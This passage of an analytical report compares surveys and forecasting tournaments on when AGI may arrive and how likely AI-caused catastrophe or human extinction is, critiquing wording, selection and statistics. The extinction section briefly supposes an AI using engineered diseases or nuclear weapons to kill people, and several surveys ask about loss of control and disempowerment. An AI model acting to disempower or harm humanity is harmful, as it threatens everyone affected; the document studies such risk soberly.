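| AI will tilt cyber conflict towards attackers | 57% | 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts |
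| Using AI in nuclear command and control is concerning | 50% | 42 people, mostly defence and weapons experts |
| AI already raises the risk of biological weapons, or will within two to three years | 70% | 25 people, mostly weapons experts |

Respondents agreed almost unanimously that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but fewer supported other limits on AI. For example, 56 percent would ban lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation, and 52 percent would ban the use of AI in mass surveillance.

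Results from the smaller groups are easily quoted without the number of respondents. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, said the survey had 111 respondents, then gave the 57 percent figure without mentioning that it came from 42 of them. Its article led with slow response times, weak legal frameworks and the government's dependence on industry expertise, and left out the AGI dates. At the launch, a biosecurity adviser told the audience that 70 percent see AI as already raising the risk of biological weapons. In the survey, 33 percent said it already does, and another 37 percent expected it to within two to three years.

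The report's figures are not always consistent. On one page, 79 percent of respondents are confident in model testing as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, while on another, 74 percent rate it four or five out of five. The report doesn't explain the gap, which may come from different ways of treating people who answered "unsure". Testing ranks first and international coordination last in both versions.

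None of the published results concerns export controls or chip location checks. The closest is the support for arms control, which, unlike export controls, requires the other side's consent. Campaigners can cite these practitioners on how soon AGI may arrive, but not on whether chip controls are the right response.

### Foreign policy experts on 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank and membership organisation, began a survey on the same day that IST opened its own. CFR's survey asked for neither an AGI date nor a probability of catastrophe. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, which CFR gathered by emailing its members and a network of similar institutes abroad. Only 237 people completed every section. Of those who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older.

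CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked respondents to place the world in 2035 on two sliders from 0 to 100. The first ran from two or three actors able to build the most advanced AI to dozens. The second ran from common international rules with enforcement to a separate set of rules for each major country.

More than 80 percent of respondents placed the world on the fragmented half of the scale for rules. Respondents were divided on the number of developers, with 46 percent leaning towards a few and 54 percent towards dozens, and only 10 percent giving a score between 40 and 60. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal think the split probably reflects two views of the technology. If progress keeps depending on ever more computing power, only a few can afford to compete, but better algorithms or chips could let many others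 catch up.

Answers also varied by age. Of the 95 people aged 65 and over, 32 percent expected a few developers, compared with 61 percent of the 65 people aged 35 to 49. If half as many people aged 65 and over had replied to CFR's emails, the overall split would have been about even, so the majority for "dozens" depends on the respondents' ages.

A slider is easy to use but hard to interpret. Someone who chooses 20 might mean that about eight actors will be able to build advanced AI, or that probably three but possibly thirty will. CFR tried to capture this uncertainty by asking people to rate their confidence in each estimate on a five-step scale from "not confident" to "extremely confident". Brandt and Segal conclude that respondents were very humble about what they could know. That is useful to hear from experts, but nobody can check the ratings, because no outcome in 2035 would show that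 someone was right to be "moderately confident". IST's percentiles caused more mistakes, but they show how many years each person's uncertainty spans.

### Eleven people on a government-led project

One workshop involved far fewer people than these surveys and gave each question much more attention. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the three-hour online session, for which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, listed 82 candidates and invited 26. Of the 11 who attended, six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience at places such as the Defense Department and the CIA.

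The forecast concerned the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* proposes testing the speedup by having some research teams work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 and others for one week with the new system. Judges who didn't know which teams had used the new system would compare the results. If nobody runs the test, a panel of experts would decide whether the system qualifies. The project counts as government-led only if the US government both decides when to start and stop developing the system and acquires the finished model, so buying a system that a company had already built would not count.

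Participants had to assume that such a system is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. Given that assumption, they put the probability that a government-led project builds it at 34 percent on average. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. For a reader who gives the assumption a 50 percent chance of being true, the overall average implies a 17 percent chance that a government-led project in the United States builds the first such system by then.

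The organisers broke the 34 percent down by type of project:

- 14 percent for a group of laboratories under government leadership
- 9 percent for a single private contractor
- 4 percent for a government laboratory
- 4 percent for a company that the government nationalises partway through
- 3 percent for a company that the government legally compels to do the work

The 90 percent interval around the main forecast, from 11 to 61 percent, expresses uncertainty about a probability. The organisers told participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain that forecaster's answer. They then averaged the lower ends and the upper ends. The resulting interval shows how far participants thought better information could change their forecasts, which a single probability can't show. IST's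 question about loss of control did not ask for such a range, so a respondent who answered 33 percent after long study looks the same as one who was guessing.

The session used a variant of the Delphi method in which participants don't have to reach agreement. After making their first forecasts, they saw data on 35 past American technologies and each other's numbers and reasons. Governments had led 23 percent of the past AI developments in the data and 78 percent of the megaprojects. Giving every category equal weight produced an estimate of 59 percent, well above most participants' first forecasts. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of the data. The participants then held a discussion before giving their final answers.

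The organisers conclude that the workshop changed few minds, partly because initial forecasts closely predicted final ones (R² = 0.9). This is weak evidence, because a high R² shows only that participants who began higher than others tended to end higher. If everyone had raised their forecast by 20 points, R² would have been 1. Better evidence is that individual changes were fairly small on average, and that people's ranges were about as wide at the end (50 points) as at the beginning (49).

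The discussion corrected at least one mistake. Participants also estimated the chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control the project, assuming that the government led one, and the final average was 46 percent. Several people had at first overlooked that assumption, which made their early answers invalid, but they were able to change them. If they had each filled in a questionnaire alone, the organisers would have had no obvious way to spot the error from the probabilities alone.

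## Estimating the chance of catastrophe

Forecasters can at least use the pace of AI progress to estimate when AGI will arrive, but they have no trend to extend when they estimate the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, because nothing like that has ever happened.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires among similar houses. For something that has never happened, a formula called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of it happening next year at 1 / (n + 2), where n is the number of years without it. Counting ten years of modern AI gives 1 in 12, or about 8 percent, while counting 10,000 years of human technology gives about 0.01 percent. The estimate depends almost entirely on which period is counted, and the formula can't determine which is right.

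Small probabilities are also hard to express. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris explains that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it, as they are in a survey. A respondent who believes the chance is 1 in 3,000 but rounds it up to "1 percent" also overstates their own belief thirtyfold, and an analyst can't tell that answer from a carefully considered 1 percent.

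Some advocates of strict precaution conclude that if forecasters can't tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, governments should treat the lower figure as the higher one. A reader of Morris's post replied that people are much more likely to say 0.001 percent when they believe something far smaller than to make the opposite mistake. If so, treating the lower figure as the higher one would correct an error that few people make.

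Offering ranges makes a survey easier, but the ranges suggest what a normal answer looks like. If the options are "under 1 percent", "1 to 5", "5 to 10", "10 to 20" and "over 20", a respondent with no firm view may choose the middle one. If the options started at one in a million, the middle one might be 0.1 percent. The national security practitioners chose from ranges when estimating the chance of catastrophe, so this may have affected their answers. People who type a number can also be influenced by how a question is presented. Examples of rare events lowered the college graduates' estimates almost a millionfold.

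Nobody may ever be able to score these forecasts. Extinction would leave no one to reward for predicting it, and most people making forecasts for 2100 won't live to see that year. Even a known outcome would barely separate a forecast of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. If no catastrophe happens, the usual squared-error penalty is 0.0001 for the first and 0.000001 for the second, so both look almost perfect. Telling them apart would take hundreds of comparable cases. If 300 independent events each had a 1 percent chance, there would be only a 5 percent chance that none of them happened (0.99³⁰⁰). At 0.1 percent each, that chance would be 74 percent.

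### AI Impacts' extinction questions

AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows that wording affects even specialists' answers. Respondents assumed that someone builds high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues also asked randomly chosen groups one of three direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

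| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

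Inability to control AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the group asked about that cause gave a median twice as high as the group asked about AI advances in general. Given the size of the groups, chance would not easily produce the difference between their means. Naming a cause probably makes the event easier to picture, and people tend to think an event is more likely when they can picture it. The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two points, which could be due to chance.

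The lower mean on the general question probably comes from its format. People answering it had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, so giving more to extinction meant giving less to something else. People asked only about extinction did not have to make that trade-off. Those answering the general question also had to assume HLMI, but that should have raised their estimates.

The median answers to the two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both 2022 and 2023 stayed at 5 and 10 percent, although the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. If respondents had based their risk estimates on how soon they expected HLMI, the medians would probably have changed. Many may have used 5 percent to mean that the risk is small but too large to ignore.

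The survey is good evidence that this concern extends beyond a few activists. The median was still 5 percent among people who had thought little about the question, compared with 9 percent among those who had thought a lot. Of respondents whose work had at least 10,000 citations, 56 percent gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, almost the same as the 58 percent of all respondents. But the survey can't show that the risk is 5 percent rather than 0.5 percent. Answers to a related question changed with its wording, so respondents' estimates are not that precise.

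### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI Impacts' respondents spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey. The Forecasting Research Institute tried giving people several months. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI and others in nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two group sizes in her introduction, but her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.)

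The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers combined these into mixed teams so that each side had to face the other's arguments. In the last stage, teams read another team's written reasoning and could revise their forecasts again.

The organisers paid participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years and gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. For questions beyond 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which paid participants more the better they predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, proposes this method for forecasts that can't be scored directly. The idea is that predicting what careful people will conclude requires weighing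 the same evidence they do. But the method can also reward someone for knowing the group well, and it can't detect an error that the whole group shares.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The practitioner survey's threshold of 10 million deaths is only about one-eightieth of the tournament's threshold for catastrophe. Hadshar reports these medians for AI:

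| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but it is much less certain because it comes from only 29 people. Grace and colleagues quote 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.10 to 0.75 percent for the superforecasters' median and 0.49 to 10 percent for the AI experts', which overlap slightly. The nuclear and biological experts' median for AI-caused extinction was 2 percent, and its interval starts at 1 percent, above the superforecasters' entire interval. The difference between specialists and superforecasters is therefore probably real,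 though its size is uncertain.

Karger recalls different figures in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, giving 6 percent for AI experts and 1 percent for superforecasters. Those are the tournament's estimates of the chance of extinction from any cause, and the 6 percent is for all the experts, not just those in AI.

The two sets of estimates also show that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives fairly similar results, 18 percent for superforecasters and 25 percent for AI experts. On extinction, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from hunting them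 down. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has yet invented, and that it would need to succeed only once.

### Why months of argument changed so little

The organisers had expected debate to bring the groups closer. Morris reports that on the most disputed questions, including extinction from AI, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that neither side changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

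In a later project with 22 people chosen for their opposing views, Karger tested whether the two sides disagreed because they had never properly engaged with each other. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25 percent and the sceptical group at about 0.1 percent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and, in his view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely moved. People might conceivably agree after 1,000 hours, though Karger sees no evidence for that.

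Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain the gap either. Morris notes that in the tournament, experts and superforecasters agreed on many short-term questions but disagreed strongly about the long-term risks those questions were meant to predict. In the later project, participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the 25-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. The next few years may therefore not show who is right, since both sides can watch the same events and keep their views.

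The groups disagree about when AGI will arrive, but this can explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, arrives by 2070. If the groups disagreed mainly about timing, this assumption should have removed most of the gap. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered this survey.) The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it.

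People seem to disagree more about how soon serious harm would follow. In Karger's later project, the sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that AI would outperform people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. "Very bad" included outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the risk estimates for 2100. Still, many of the sceptics evidently expected danger to come eventually.

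Broader beliefs about the world probably affect forecasters' estimates too. People who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others, which suggests that some see society as fragile while others expect governments and companies to respond in time. An argument about AI alone would do little to change either view.

Each group also has weaknesses that could make its estimates too high or too low. People who worry about extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it, and the specialists in existential risk gave the highest median for AI, 4.75 percent. But the nuclear and biological experts had not built careers on AI, and their 2 percent was closer to the AI experts' figure than to the superforecasters'. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. They may know too little about AI, and the Forecasting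 Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did.

Reciprocal scoring appears to favour the lower estimates, because participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to see less risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for AI experts. However, the experts' figure comes from five people, and superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar says superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another.

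Karger and colleagues suggest that people on both sides may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, which fits this explanation. This doesn't show that they were wrong, since someone who expects danger only from much more capable AI would forecast the same way. The tournament is most useful for showing what the disagreement is about, and it gives no good reason to treat either 0.38 or 3 percent as the true risk.

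### Risk with a capability, and with safeguards

Morris suggests that future tournaments ask how likely an event is depending on which path society takes. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. They estimated this probability under different conditions, including one in which a language model matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

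| Condition | Median expert's annual probability | Chance over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| Language models match the virologists | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same capability, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

One safeguard was a legal requirement to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, which can be used to make viruses. The other was a set of protections on AI models, including keeping them proprietary and making them harder to trick into giving dangerous help. The median expert estimated that the capability would raise the annual risk by 1.2 percentage points and that the safeguards would remove 1.1 of those points.

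Sarma and colleagues recommend sets of figures like these, which show how much a decision might change the risk. The difference between 1.5 and 0.4 percent is an estimate of one policy's effect. Multiplying it by at least 100,000 deaths gives at least 1,100 expected deaths avoided each year, which an official can compare with the cost of screening. The comparison between the two percentages also depends less on each expert's general optimism or pessimism. An expert who gives 3 and 0.8 percent disagrees with one who gives 1.5 and 0.4 about the level of risk, but both think the safeguards would remove nearly three-quarters of it.

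The design also makes the forecast easier to update. Most of the experts expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but the researchers found in 2025 that a model had probably done so already. Because the survey gives separate figures, a reader can move from the baseline to the higher estimate. A single overall probability would have included the experts' mistaken date, and correcting it would have required running the survey again.

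The three figures are still opinions about an event with very little history, from experts who had just been wrong about something much easier to measure. A forecast that assumes a country requires screening also does not necessarily measure the effect of requiring it. Such a country may also take biological threats seriously in other ways, and a respondent who imagines it may give a low figure partly for those reasons. The question should therefore tell people to hold everything else fixed. The 0.4 percent figure also covers the safeguards as a package, so an official who can pass the screening law but not control AI models would need a separate estimate for screening alone.

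### Delphi studies and step-by-step models

In the MIT-led Delphi study of 2026, 272 experts prioritised AI risks, far too many for a single discussion. The repeated rounds of a Delphi study can also help explain why experts disagree. If answers move closer together after participants read the reasons given, some of the original spread probably came from misunderstandings or missing facts, while any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real.

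Answers can also converge because people don't like to stand out. Researchers can check for this by showing half the experts only the group's answers and the other half the reasons as well. If both halves change their answers by the same amount, the reasons made little difference. Even when the reasons persuade people, agreement among experts doesn't show that they are right.

A list of experts' priorities also doesn't show how likely they think each risk is. They may put a risk first because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or because extra work on it would do the most good. Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4 percent versus 2.13 percent. But when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among different risks, they gave the largest share to AI. Someone who saw only how they divided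 the money might have concluded that they thought AI was the more likely cause.

Delphi studies can be more useful when the experts estimate the parts of a problem instead of the whole. For cyberattacks, analysts split an attack into the steps that it needs and multiply the estimates together:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × loss per successful attack

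Here is an invented example for attacks that lock a company's files and demand a ransom:

| Estimate | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts by each group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of spreading through it, once in | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of locking the files, once spread | 50% | 50% |
| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
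| Expected annual loss | $30 million | $180 million |

AI makes the expected loss six times as large because it triples the number of attempts and doubles the chance that each one succeeds. A company can also use the table to estimate the effect of a defence. If better monitoring halved the chance that an attacker who uses AI spreads through the network, the expected loss would fall to $90 million.

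SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers ran a Delphi study in which experts estimated how such figures would change with an AI system's scores on cybersecurity tests. They also had language models act as experts. Because the experts gave ranges, the researchers could repeatedly draw a value from each range and see how widely the final results varied.

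Suppose each of the six estimates in the example could be half or double its stated value. If the errors are independent, the expected loss could plausibly be about five times too high or too low (2 to the power of √6). If the experts share a mistaken view of AI and all six errors run in the same direction, the expected loss could be wrong by a factor of 64. Splitting up the problem makes each judgement easier to check, for instance against records of past attacks, but it doesn't make the judgements independent. The model also leaves out any kind of attack that its builders didn't think of. This is a modest problem for ransom attacks, which companies have suffered for years, but a much larger one for human extinction, because nobody has observed any of the steps.

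## Comparing forecasts from different groups

By late 2026, serious sources had given dates for human-level AI ranging from 2027 to 2098. Readers can explain much of this spread by checking five things about each forecast, in this order: the event, the respondents, the date they were asked, any condition attached and the statistic reported. The event comes first because two groups that forecast different events can give different dates without disagreeing.

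The table sets out the main forecasts in this way. The dates for weakly general AI and the first general AI system are Metaculus medians from the second half of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and its August successor give the dates for an automated coder, which a leading AI company would value above its human software engineers. The AI safety leaders attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading figures in work on extinction risk.

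| Event | Respondents | Asked | Condition | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Science continues without major disruption | 50 percent chance by 2042 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people (FAOL) | The same survey | December 2024 | None | 50 percent chance by 2098 |
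| Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | It happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| "AGI-like" system, at human level in all domains | 111 national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | None | Median P50 2032 |
| AI can fully automate over 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy | 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | None | Median P50 2033 |
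| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | None | Median September 2027 |
| First general AI system | About 1,900 Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | None | Median November 2030 |
| Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Unclear at the time | Median mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | 60 percent chance by January 2030 |

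Each study asked about a different event, which the shared label "AGI" obscures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts using another definition, which was AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. This standard is higher than most in the table but covers only one kind of work, so a date for it could be earlier or later than the others.

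The groups of respondents range in size from one person to about 1,900. Anyone can join Metaculus, as the news site The Decoder notes, so its median forecast reflects the views of whoever chose to take part.

The date when forecasters are asked matters most if they change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first few months of 2026. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave medians of October 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for the first general AI system. By mid-2026, Metaculus users had moved their median for weakly general AI to June 2028, and later that year they moved it to September 2027.

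A running forecast's older values are useful for comparing it with a one-off survey. The AI researchers gave their dates in December 2024, so the fair comparison is with the Metaculus forecast from that winter. Using that winter's date for the first general AI system, July 2032, instead of the more recent November 2030 narrows the gap between the two groups by about 20 months.

The conditions a forecast assumes can be hard to find. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, while some of its forecasters assumed that they did not. The project now forecasts when an event would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. A slowdown can only delay the event, so anyone who thinks a slowdown is possible should expect a later date than the project's.

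The last check is whether the forecasts report the same statistic. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2195. That range describes one person's uncertainty. The safety leaders' answers for AGI run from 2027 to 2045, but this range shows how much 59 people's middle estimates differ. Although it is much narrower, each of the 59 could be as unsure as Kokotajlo is.

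Combining medians from different questions can also give inconsistent results. Metaculus users expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to their median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before they expect the first general AI system. No individual forecaster necessarily expects this order, because only 357 people answered the question about the 28 months, and their own dates for weakly general AI may differ from the larger crowd's.

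### Putting LEAP's 2050 on the same footing

The LEAP experts' date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, unlike the practitioners' 2032. Without that condition, the experts' medians imply a chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

The practitioners' median P90 was 2040, so the typical practitioner gives a probability of about 90 percent for a date around 2040, while the typical LEAP expert gives a little over 20 percent. A reader who sees only "2032" and "2050" could easily miss how large this difference is.

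The multiplication is exact for one person but not for a panel, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Here are two invented panels of three people:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it comes before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel: A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **40%** |
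| Second panel: D | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| E | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| F | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **18%** |

Both panels would publish medians of 80 and 50 percent, but the median chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent in one and 18 percent in the other. Real panels are probably more like the first, since people who are confident that AGI will come this century tend to expect it sooner. So 40 percent is a reasonable guide. The Forecasting Research Institute could publish the actual median by multiplying each panelist's two answers and taking the median of the results.

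### The claimed match with professional forecasters

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the practitioners' timelines "sit close to the professional forecasting community's predictions." They cite the AI Futures Project's model and the Metaculus question on weakly general AI.

The Metaculus question is a poor match for the practitioners' event. A system could resolve it by passing four tests, one of them an Atari game, and still be far from human level in all domains. Its median date was also earlier, about two years away in the summer of 2026 compared with about six for the practitioners, and it later moved closer still. The question about the first general AI system would have been a better comparison, because the event is harder and its date of November 2030 is nearer to the practitioners' 2032.

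The AI Futures Project forecasts several events, so the result of the comparison depends on which one the reader picks. Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028 is for an automated coder. The project's closest equivalent to AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the start of 2026, Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, predicted such an AI for about January 2035, three years later than the practitioners did. It is fair to call the two forecasts "close", but the comparison relies on one person's forecast of an event with a higher bar.

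Neither source represents professional forecasters very well, because one is an open crowd and the other is a small group that builds its own model. LEAP's superforecasters have a proven record in tournaments. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2047, which is 15 years later than the practitioners' date. Two of the authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, so this was an obvious comparison to include.

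The closest match to the practitioners in the table is the safety leaders, whom the sentence doesn't cite. Their median is 2033. Of the 59 leaders, 73 percent put the 50 percent date at 2035 or earlier, compared with 80 percent of the practitioners. The two percentages measure the same thing, and with groups of this size the difference could easily be chance. The practitioners' dates therefore look most like those of people who work on extinction risk, even though the event the safety leaders forecast includes physical work. One leader said that restricting the question to computer jobs would make the date one to three years earlier.

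### What definitions can't explain

Groups that each forecast two events put very different gaps between the dates. The gap is about three years for the two general AI questions on Metaculus, 20 for LEAP's experts and 56 for AI Impacts' researchers, so readers cannot adjust for different definitions by subtracting a standard number of years.

Forecasts are easier to compare when one event could hardly happen without the other. The safety leaders' question uses much of AI Impacts' wording on full automation of labour, including the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The main change is that AI has to be able to do over 90 percent of roles instead of all of them. Machines that could do every role could also do 90 percent of them, so full automation should have the later date, and it does (2098, compared with 2033). The difference in definitions could in principle account for the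 whole gap, if AI took another 65 years to become able to do the last tenth of roles.

Readers of the safety leaders' survey disagreed about why its dates were closer together than those in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Half of the leaders' dates fall between 2031 and 2036, while the middle half of AI Impacts' dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. One reader thought that replacing "all" with "90 percent" in the question had removed most of the uncertainty. Another thought the main reason was that the surveys covered different people. The two surveys can't show which reader was right, because neither group answered the other's question. AI Impacts could settle much of the disagreement by giving a random part of its next sample the 90 percent version.

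The practitioners and the superforecasters are easier to compare, because the practitioners also gave a date for superintelligence. Their median for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains was 2038. Such a system would outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every office job, which is the main requirement of LEAP's definition of AGI. The superforecasters don't expect LEAP's AGI until 2047, so the practitioners expect what looks like the harder event nine years sooner.

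LEAP's extra requirements on sale, cost and the panel's agreement could account for part of this gap. Including the 20 practitioners who said superintelligence would never follow AGI would also make their group's median date later. But the superforecasters' date would be later too without its condition. The two groups almost certainly disagree about AI itself, probably by about a decade.

They may disagree less about the next few years. The superforecasters expect AI to pass the eight-hour software threshold in 2028, and Kokotajlo expects an automated coder in about the same year. An automated coder is a different and probably harder milestone, but both forecasts have AI doing long stretches of software work before the end of the decade. The superforecasters then expect AGI about 19 years later. In an earlier version of Kokotajlo's forecast, described by the AI Futures Project, superintelligence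 followed the automated coder after only one year.

The length of that short interval depends largely on one parameter in the model, which sets how quickly AI gets better at judging which research is worth doing. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1, which he has since raised to 2.3. When Lifland put his own number into Kokotajlo's forecast, the interval grew from 1 year to 1.75 years. This parameter would not be the main issue for a superforecaster who expects AI to need many years to learn the work of every profession.

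Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about when the automated coder will arrive, although they share a definition, a model and most of their evidence. Lifland guesses that the biggest reason is "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland's instinct is that it will take longer. Forecasters who agree on definitions can therefore still have a real disagreement that argument cannot resolve.

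### Why some groups give earlier dates

The groups closest to AI safety, AI policy or the laboratories forecast the earliest dates for AGI. Their members may know more than other people, or they may have come together for reasons other than what they know.

Selection is easiest to see in the safety leaders' survey. Besides AGI dates, respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. The AI researchers' median was far lower, at 5 percent, though part of the difference comes from how respondents interpreted disempowerment. One leader put extinction alone below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and said that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The organisers published answers only from people who agreed to share them,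 and warned that the group was self-selected and probably leaned towards concern.

One critic thought this warning too mild. He described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly for their shared outlook, have them read memos by central figures in that circle, poll them, and present the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of the thinking on extinction risk and AI safety.

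The organiser who replied accepted that an event about extinction risk selects for a certain outlook, but doubted that the memos had changed many answers. The organisers highlighted some memos at first but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and many people probably took the survey before reading them. He also pointed to the wide range of views in the results. A third participant listed five other circles that worry about extinction, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause, and an attendee estimated that about half of these were decently represented. The third participant's larger complaint was that the survey averaged the answers of a few real leaders with those of many people who were not leaders.

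Most of this exchange concerned priorities and risk, but selection can also affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive. As another reader pointed out, people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of AI safety. People who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

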